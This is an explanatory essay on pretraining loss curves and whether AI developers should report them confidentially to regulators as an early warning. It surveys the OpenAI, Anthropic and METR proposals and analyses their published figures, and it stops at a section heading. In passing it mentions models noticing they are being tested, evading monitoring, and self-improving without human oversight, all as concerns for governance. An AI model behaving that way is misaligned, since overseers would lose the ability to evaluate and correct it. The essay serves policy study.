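# Should AI companies report pretraining loss curves to regulators as an early warning?

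## What is pretraining loss, and what is a loss curve?

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text before its developer trains it further into an assistant. A lower loss means better predictions. AI companies use it constantly in their own research but rarely share it. In late 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

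Both men were writing about pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and to hold off crossing each one until they can understand and monitor their models better. This would restrict development, which goes well beyond publishing a chart. A government could instead require companies to report pretraining loss confidentially to an oversight body, without limiting development or making the figures public. The reports would serve as an early warning that much more capable models are on the way. Whether this is a good idea depends on what pretraining loss measures.

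### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match English words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers splits into 27 tokens.

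Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to make this prediction from a very large body of text. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe a loop in which the model predicts the next word at each position, and an algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model to reduce the error. The correct answer is the word that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is an open model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its developer trained it on over 15 trillion tokens.

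Predicting what comes next in a text can require knowledge, as Jurafsky and Martin show with unfinished sentences. To complete "The square root of 4 is ...", a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is ...", it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf. A model that keeps getting better at these predictions over trillions of tokens picks up a great deal of knowledge.

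Pretraining produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. According to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. Pretraining loss describes only the base model, so it would not change if a company doubled its spending on reinforcement learning.

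### From probabilities to a loss figure

To compute the loss on a text of n tokens, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, take the logarithm of each, average them and reverse the sign:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(correct token)

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

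Suppose the text "So long and thanks for" continues with "all the fish.", where the full stop is the fourth token. The probabilities below for "all" and "the" come from Jurafsky and Martin; those for "fish" and the full stop are invented.

| Correct next token | Probability from the model | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| . | 0.25 | 1.39 |

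The right-hand column adds up to 2.98, and dividing by four gives a loss of about 0.745. A model trained on text without the phrase might give "fish" a probability of only 0.01, which alone would raise the loss to 1.77.

Perplexity expresses the loss L on another scale, as e^L. In the example it is about 2.11, which means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

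Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If the logarithms are natural, these convert to perplexities of about 2.69 and 2.14, and the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rises from 37% to 47%. The logarithms appear to be natural, because Raschka averages the negative natural log of each probability when explaining how to compute the values on OpenAI's chart. Natural logarithms are also the usual convention in the field, and a programming textbook from Manning defines perplexity as the exponential of the loss. With logarithms to base 2, a loss of 0.99 would mean a perplexity of 1.99.

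These numbers depend heavily on the text used to measure them. A model that has memorised a passage will predict it almost perfectly, so researchers measure loss on held-out data, which is text they keep out of training for this purpose. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that evaluations commonly report one perplexity for a whole body of held-out text, although any such body mixes many kinds of language. Their own benchmark separates 546 kinds. OpenAI's held-out data come from its own codebase, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The 0.76 figure therefore measures how well one model predicts OpenAI's code, and the same model would get a different figure on novels or chemistry papers. A model that splits the same text into different tokens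 would also get a different figure. Taylor and McCoy found in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that the choice of tokens could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%.

### Why lower loss means better compression, and why it never reaches zero

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, and he means it literally. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, using arithmetic coding. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each token, it narrows the interval to a slice whose relative width is the probability the model gave that token. In the "fish" example, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.44, then 0.34, then 0.20, then 0.05. Any number inside the final slice identifies all four tokens, and writing one down takes about five binary digits, compared with 104 for storing the same words as ordinary characters at eight binary digits each.

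A better model gives the real text wider slices, and a wider slice needs fewer digits. The receiver must have the same model to decode the message. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces this arrangement to Schmidhuber and Heil, who in the 1990s used a small neural network to predict characters and shared the trained network between the encoder and the decoder.

The match between loss and file size is exact except for a little rounding. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calls −log₂ p the surprisal of a token, measured in bits, and loss is the average surprisal. Dividing a natural-log loss by 0.693 converts it to bits, so OpenAI's figures come to 1.43 bits per token for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for the later model. The later model could therefore compress the same held-out code into about 23% less space.

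Compression has a limit, however, and so does loss. Text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. After "So long and thanks for", some people write "all" and others write "everything", and nothing earlier in the sentence settles which. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have an average length below the entropy of its source, a result that *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) applies to language models. In symbols, the expected loss is

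E[L] = H + D

where H is the entropy per token, the uncertainty that belongs to the text itself, and D is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. D cannot be negative. Better training can push it towards zero, but H stays where it is.

Nobody knows the floor H for OpenAI's code or for any other large body of real text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with loss limits. Without knowing the floor, it is hard to judge how large any single improvement is. Suppose a company's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.70, the company has removed 40% of the error that could still be removed, but if the floor is 0.30, it has removed 8%.

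Loss has no upper limit. A model that gives zero probability to a token that then occurs has an infinite loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it would be just as capable. The example is artificial, but loss and ability are different things, and someone could deliberately make a model's loss a poor guide to its ability.

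### Three different loss curves

People use "loss curve" for at least three kinds of plot, so a rule that only required companies to report their loss curves would let them choose which kind to report.

A training-run curve follows one model through pretraining, with loss on the vertical axis and the amount of training so far on the horizontal. It usually drops steeply and then flattens. It is the only one of the plots that shows how a model is doing during training. An outsider who received it during the run would know that the run was under way and roughly how far it had got. The outsider could also see whether the new model was doing better than an earlier one, possibly weeks before it was finished, if they had the earlier model's curve on the same held-out data.

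OpenAI and Anthropic published something else, a model-to-model trend. Here each point is a finished base model, placed by its final loss and a date. OpenAI's version covers 13 models, and Cotra and colleagues used it to estimate that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. An outsider learns about the pace of progress from a trend like this, and whether the pace is changing. The news comes late, though, because a model has to finish pretraining before it can appear, and if the company plots only released models the delay is longer still. (OpenAI's chart does include one internal model.)

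Developers also use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the computation spent on training. They fit a scaling law to a series of small runs and extrapolate to the large run they are planning. An outsider who saw the fit would learn what loss a company expects from a model it has not yet started to train. The fit would also help show whether loss fell because the company spent more or because it found a better training method, which a plot of loss against dates doesn't distinguish. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart but wanted to see it redrawn with computation on the horizontal axis.

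Such a fit can show how much more efficient a developer's training has become. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small developer Magic, reports matching a leading open base model with about one-fiftieth of the computation. Magic then trained a stronger model for about $4 million, and estimated from its scaling laws that reaching the same performance without its improvements would have cost more than $100 million. These are the company's own figures, but a regulator that counted only computation would have had little reason to examine such a small run.

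### What would make loss an early warning

Current oversight relies mostly on other measurements, such as training compute and capability evaluations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Small academic-style experiments, such as those in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), use up to about 10^19 FLOPs. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 FLOPs. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate key steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

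An early warning must arrive before the harm and be tied to it, and someone must be able to act on it. A river gauge upstream of a town meets all three conditions if the town has sirens and high ground. A gauge in the town square would detect the flood too late, when people could already see it. A gauge on a different river might give prompt readings, but they would be irrelevant to the town. Even an accurate gauge upstream wouldn't help during a night flood if its readings went to an office that is closed at night.

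Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a method of detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress from benchmark scores, and presents it as a possible early warning that would give the world more time to respond. In simulations with synthetic data, the method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. That is quick for a statistical test, but the acceleration would already have been under way for those months, and benchmarks can't be run until there is a working model to test.

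Loss looks better on this count because a company can measure it during pretraining, before there is an assistant to evaluate or release. But it is less closely tied to harm. Raschka finds it fascinating how well the figures still track the performance people perceive in practice, though he also notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. A figure of 0.76 does not show what a model can do with software flaws or pathogens. Acting on the figure depends less on its value than on who receives it, what else they know about the model, and whether they have the power to ask for more.

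## Who has proposed sharing loss data, with whom, and for what?

Most people who have written about loss figures since November want companies to publish them, or to stop training when the figures reach an agreed level. Sending the figures confidentially to a government body would have different consequences.

| | Who sees the loss figures | Purpose | What follows a worrying figure |
|---|---|---|---|
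| Publishing | Everyone, including competitors | To let outsiders follow the pace of progress | Public argument, and whatever other companies decide to do |
| Limiting | Whoever checks that companies keep to the limit | To hold back development until safety work catches up | The company waits |
| Confidential reporting | An oversight body that the law forbids to publish them | To give a government advance notice | The body asks for more information, and acts if it has the power |

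A company can do any of these without the others. OpenAI published its losses even though no companies had agreed on a limit. A company could keep to a limit without showing anyone its figures, but outsiders would then have to trust that it had. A regulator could receive loss figures for years without delaying a model.

### Calls to publish

OpenAI made its data public. Pachocki admits that competitors now have a clearer picture of where the company stands as a result, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He hopes perplexity will become a standard way to compare developers and will inform safety standards across the industry.

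Two days later METR published Cotra and colleagues' analysis of the figures, which found the sharp acceleration in 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured that acceleration before. Several people then asked for more such data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as hoping that other companies would follow. Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many schemes for pacing. Another member of METR's staff, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, was less sure that perplexity was the right metric for pacing, but still thought it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

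Mowshowitz wants every frontier developer to publish loss scores, and names Anthropic and Google. Ideally the scores would be comparable between companies, but he would accept scores that are not, because at first he cares most about how loss changes from one model to the next within a family. A company could meet this modest request with its own test data and its own way of splitting text into tokens, and the result would still show whether its progress was speeding up. He also thinks that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture".

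Mowshowitz challenged Anthropic to give its reasons if it thought perplexity was a poor metric. The company had said it preferred capability evaluations, but he complained that it had named no concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses along with his objections to limits based on them.

None of these calls to publish includes a plan for what to do if a figure looks alarming. Researchers, journalists and officials could use the published figures as evidence, but they would have to decide how to respond.

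### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki calls for shared safety measures and links to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had called in September for a slowdown in AI development. Pachocki added a suggestion for something companies could measure.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the key paragraph of Pachocki's article in full. In that paragraph, Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark of general intelligence, however much of the development work AI has taken over. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's data falls to between 0.68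 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and concedes that developers may not be testing for them today.

He also expects that, in the same range, the methods developers now use to audit a model's alignment will work less well, and models will more often notice that they are in a test or in training. So a low loss worries him both because the model may have abilities that nobody has looked for and because the tools for looking will be weaker.

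In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) gives some of Pachocki's other reasons for choosing loss. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and models do not max it out as they do ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, a stage that may carry its own risks. The article puts OpenAI's unreleased model from November at 0.732, which is close to the range that concerns Pachocki.

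He asks developers to share norms for evaluating such models and for attacking the safety cases made for them (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). These norms would include shared standards of transparency and would be ready by the time anyone first uses the models. He also asks developers for the common limits, which would rest on "perplexity and other measurements". Each limit would hold until developers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Another limit would then follow, with its own milestone.

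A developer whose next model would cross the limit would therefore have to wait, possibly for a long time, because nobody can schedule a research breakthrough. It is less clear who would enforce this. Kaplan reads the proposal as one that each company would adopt on its own, and Pachocki does not say who would judge whether companies had kept to it. Davidmanheim reports that Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI soon told critics that the company was not making a specific proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did connect the idea to government. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he recalled that companies had agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards, and said that a discussion of perplexity could help. But he too was hoping for agreement within the field. The part of Pachocki's plan closest to reporting is the "shared transparency standards".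 A regulator could be one of the recipients, but Pachocki does not suggest this in that paragraph.

Critics on LessWrong doubted the limits. Davidmanheim pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic split text into tokens differently, which makes a naive comparison unfair, and would rather stop all training until companies have agreed on rules. Zach Stein-Perlman objected to the milestone because he thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. He would prefer caps on compute or, failing that, delays before companies deploy new models.

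### A stricter limit, with a referee

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They examine a simpler rule than Pachocki's, under which no company would train a model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

Their main worry is what they call an overhang. A company that stops at the limit but keeps looking for better training methods will accumulate methods it can't use on a frontier model. If the limit then loosens, or the company breaks it, the company can apply them all at once and may return to near the level it would have reached without the limit. In the meantime, someone could also steal or leak the methods, which would help developers who had never agreed to the limit.

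Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of pacing have similar problems. Companies that move computing power away from capabilities research can later move it back, and companies that delay deployment build up a stock of more capable models to release later. They still favour a perplexity limit because an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained by the delay. They would favour the limit much more strongly if it also restricted the search for better pretraining methods.

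They also worry that post-training could continue under the limit, and they find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers. They see this as a reason to add further limits later. They think it would count against the first limit only if companies used that limit as an excuse to avoid others, and they consider this danger smaller than the benefit of having a real standard to build on.

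They say more than Pachocki about who should see what. A third party would prepare one dataset for testing every company's models and would judge whether each had kept to the limit. Technical auditors would see far more than a loss figure. They would read the pretraining algorithms and the training data to make sure nobody had made the loss look worse than it should, and they might even train a model further themselves to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

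A regulator that received loss reports would need some of the same help, because it too would want comparable figures and a way to check them. Pachocki says the weaknesses of his proposal include the unknown floor and the fact that loss is detached from evaluations anyone could act on. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about either, because they see these as problems for deciding *when* to slow down, and they already think companies should slow down now. The problems would matter more to a regulator that wanted an early warning, because it would be collecting the data to decide when to act.

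### Several measures, and people inside the company

Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build their own successors and people lose control of the process. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to limits based on loss because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds and developers could easily make it look worse. He also argues that a cap on pretraining alone could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

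According to 机器之心, he therefore proposes tracking several measures together. Companies would keep tracking loss and add a capabilities index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, for models that have finished post-training. They would test internally whether a model can evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still has a human in the loop. In the outlet's paraphrase, loss would remain an "early warning tool", which fits Kaplan's view that loss can forecast a model's strength.

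The plan also includes embedded evaluators, who are independent auditors working inside a company with access much like an employee's. They would test strong unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. The arrangement makes sense if the main danger is that AI will accelerate AI research, because a company can use a model for its own research long before selling access to it.

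Kaplan also takes up Amodei's idea of a cooling-off period. After training a new frontier model, a developer would wait a number of days before using it for capabilities research, which would leave time to evaluate it. As 机器之心 describes it, the wait begins when training ends, regardless of the measurements. That avoids a difficulty with Pachocki's limits, which require people to agree beforehand on how low a loss is too low. But waiting some days is a much weaker restraint than waiting until someone invents a better monitor.

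Amodei wants to put some of this into law. On 30 November he published a sequel to his September essay with principles for AI legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The principles include requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic decided that the next model called for higher standards than the company could yet meet,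 and restricted its own development without a loss limit.

Before Anthropic published any losses, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three other figures to share with the public, third parties and governments: how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Evaluators from several outside organisations would monitor these figures from within the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents. An embedded evaluator with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams could presumably ask for pretraining loss as well.

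Anthropic may have already shared loss data in confidence with METR, an independent evaluator. METR has written a report on the pace of AI research at Anthropic, and the public version has redactions. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the full version contains perplexity scores, because they would be a natural thing to look at. He was guessing and had no private information. METR depends on the access a company chooses to give it, whereas a regulator could have the legal power to demand the figures.

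### Reporting to governments

Proposals for reporting to governments predate the debate about loss. In 2023 Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They suggested a pilot in which leading developers would voluntarily share information about their models with the British government, to help officials understand the technology before they had to regulate it.

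The next year, Noam Kolt and colleagues made a broader proposal in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They wanted developers to report safety-critical information to government, others in the industry and civil society. Different groups could receive different information, which matters for anything commercially sensitive. The reports would help developers manage risks and help policymakers write better-targeted rules. Under both proposals, a worrying report would lead to better-informed decisions. Neither is built around pretraining loss or sets a level at which a developer must stop training.

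A more recent American proposal, a framework published in October 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the framework would give officials more information about this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. The automation of research is also the subject of the first of Anthropic's three measurements. Loss would give officials different information, because it describes the base model the research produces, whether people or AI did the work.

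Confidential reporting of loss to a regulator combines these two ideas. It takes the measurement from the debate about pacing, where Pachocki and others want companies to publish loss or use it to limit development, and the recipient from older proposals that let a government learn things the public may not. None of the people discussed above appears to have explicitly proposed this combination, though someone else may have. It would be wrong to credit OpenAI with it, since Pachocki's limits are for developers to adopt themselves.

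The combination would require less of companies than a limit does. Suppose a developer reported that its new base model's loss had fallen much faster than expected from its earlier models. The regulator could ask whether the improvement came from more compute or a better method, what post-training the company planned, and which evaluations it would run before its own staff used the model. Training could continue in the meantime, unless another law allowed the regulator to stop it.

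## What do the loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic show?

OpenAI's published figures show the kind of sudden fall that a regulator receiving loss reports would watch for. The loss of its base models hardly changed from 2023 to the end of 2025, then fell more in 2026 than it had in total since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026, but it is harder to tell whether it fell faster than before.

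### OpenAI's 13 models

OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same fixed set of held-out code. Private code makes good test text because it isn't on the internet, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning teams, reports that the team behind GPT-4.5 already relied on loss more than on task benchmarks. The team thought of pretraining as compression, and on that view even a small improvement in loss can greatly change a model's behaviour.

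Pachocki matches levels of loss with abilities, as the journalist 杨 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. At a loss of about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could reason effectively in a chain of thought, which led to OpenAI's later reasoning models. Below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. At about 0.76, a model began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's researchers saw answers to questions they had thought about for years appear in their workplace chat.

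Pachocki made these matches after the abilities had appeared. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

Loss plateaued for a long time between GPT-4 and the models of 2026. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.904 for both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and 0.902 for o3, all very close to GPT-4. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had made little progress on this measure. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, apart from the extra size of GPT-4.5. By November 2026, however, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761, and the unreleased model was at 0.732.

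### METR's two lines

To measure how sharply the trend changed, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. A fit of this kind usually works as follows:

1. Choose a possible date for the break.
2. Draw one line up to that date and another onwards from the same point, with the slopes that make the squared vertical distances to the data as small as possible in total.
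3. Repeat this for other possible dates, and keep the date with the smallest total.

With time t in years and the break at time τ, the result for OpenAI is

L(t) = L(τ) + 0.022 (τ − t) before the break

L(t) = L(τ) − 0.156 (t − τ) after the break

Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fitted line drops by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 between the release of GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and the break.

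The change in slope makes a large difference to any forecast. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70, the upper end of the range that worries Pachocki, in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old rate.

The figure of seven is uncertain because the fit has four adjustable numbers (a level, two slopes and a date) and no more than 13 points to determine them. The second slope depends only on the few models released since the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from about four to about ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. METR was cautious in leaving the unreleased model out of the fit, because that model's loss is well below GPT-6.2 Astra's and including it would probably have made the second slope steeper.

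### Why did loss start falling faster?

METR treats the cause of the break as an open question and considers what additional data would help answer it. One possible cause is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. According to 杨, Pachocki says that AI already contributes ideas for pretraining algorithms and that an avalanche of fundamental advances could come as early as 2027. If AI caused the break, loss could keep falling at the new rate or faster.

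LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks that public information largely explains the break and that METR should have included this explanation in its analysis. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Industry observers also widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research at once, and then scaled up with computing power it already had. If so, much of the fall reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should slow once the company has used up the backlog.

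gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. It fits the long plateau well. But it doesn't rule out help from AI, which could have made some of the accumulated research possible or helped OpenAI to apply it quickly.

Dates and losses alone can't show whether an improvement came from extra spending or better methods. The plot of loss against training compute that Raschka asked for would help to separate the two, but someone would still have to ask OpenAI whether people or AI had found the methods.

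METR's researchers have also looked at why general capability scores show no matching break. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, they hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chart runs from Claude 1 to three models that the company has not released. 机器之心 gives these values, with dates to the nearest month:

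| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
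| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November. The unreleased model from November has the lowest loss, and Kaplan confirms that it is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally.

Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but each company measured its models on its own code, so the figures don't show that Fable 5.2 predicts text three times as well. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes can be compared. But the slopes are also on different scales, because a fall of 0.02 on Anthropic's code may take more or less progress than the same fall on OpenAI's. Readers can therefore compare only the shapes of the curves, meaning whether and when each curve bends, and how sharply relative to its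 own past.

The recent speedup in falling loss is less clear in Anthropic's curve than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR has updated its analysis to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years before, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

机器之心's own figures show loss falling only slightly faster across the recent released models, although it describes a steep downward turn in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. If the second period ends with the unreleased November model instead, the rate doubles to about 0.043 a year. But that calculation dates one model by its release and the other before its release, which makes the recent fall look faster than it was.

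The three unreleased models are easier to compare with one another. Their loss fell by 0.013 in three months, a rate of 0.052 a year, but three months is a very short time to judge a trend. 机器之心 also lists no models between February 2025 and April 2026, so Anthropic's loss could have started falling faster in that gap.

### Could the break be an artifact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but thinks it is possible. The measurement could have affected the curve in several ways, some of which would exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, while others could account for part of the fall in 2026 itself.

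OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token carries more information and is harder to predict, which raises the average loss even if the model is no worse.

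Suppose the newer tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.859 on the scale used for GPT-4. The chart would not show a real improvement of about 0.05 between the two models, so OpenAI's progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. Correcting for this would reduce the second slope from seven times the first to roughly four times. The 2026 fall would remain, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again that year.

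The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Chance is unlikely to explain the break, because OpenAI tested every model on the same text and the later models' losses are much lower. Suppose the set had only 10,000 tokens, and the difference between two models' losses on a single token had a standard deviation of 1. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.01. The gap between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.141, or 14 times that. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the gap. It could easily exceed the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3. A small set is also more likely to be unusual in some way that favours newer models, and testing every model on the same text doesn't correct for that.

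The dates are a further weakness because they don't show when a company finished pretraining. METR used release dates, and the label on OpenAI's chart, which Raschka reproduces, refers to "release or evaluation date". If OpenAI used to wait nine months before releasing a base model and now waits three, then models released nine months apart, in February and November 2026, would have finished pretraining fifteen months apart. The fall after the break would then be about 0.094 a year, a little over four times the old rate, instead of 0.156.

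Those delays are hypothetical, but Anthropic's figures show that dates can matter this much. With 机器之心's September date for Fable 5.2, the rate since Mythos Preview is 0.031 a year instead of 0.022, which a reader could easily mistake for an acceleration.

A company can also release several models built on the same base model, or on very similar ones. OpenAI seems to have done this with GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose losses are nearly identical. Each such release adds another point at nearly the same loss, which flattens the trend even if the company is making progress on a new base model.

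Ord has also questioned the use of code as test text. Companies now put more emphasis on code in training, so newer models might do better on OpenAI's test without improving as much at predicting other text. Raschka cites deciding how much code to include in training as an example of the unglamorous work behind better pretraining, which makes this more plausible. A company that doubled the share of code in its training data could considerably lower its model's loss on code while the loss on history or biology stayed the same.

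*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) examines whether the choice of text used to measure loss makes much difference. It covers 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the losses of their base models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all more recent than anything the models had trained on, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. When Ivanov used each set, together with the models' release dates, to predict their scores on a capabilities index, the results were much the same.

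This makes it less likely that code alone produced the break, but it isn't a direct test of OpenAI's models. Each of Ivanov's three sets combined several datasets, and the losses on individual datasets didn't always correlate as strongly, whereas OpenAI's test text comes from a single codebase. A strong correlation across 19 models from different developers also doesn't rule out a sudden shift towards code at one company in early 2026. OpenAI could largely answer Ord by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose. Anthropic's curve can't resolve this, because Anthropic also tested its models on code.

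These doubts give more reason to distrust the figure of seven than to dismiss the fall in loss. With either hypothetical correction alone, loss still falls about four times as fast as before, although several errors in the same direction could reduce the difference further.

### Would a regulator have learned anything in spring 2026?

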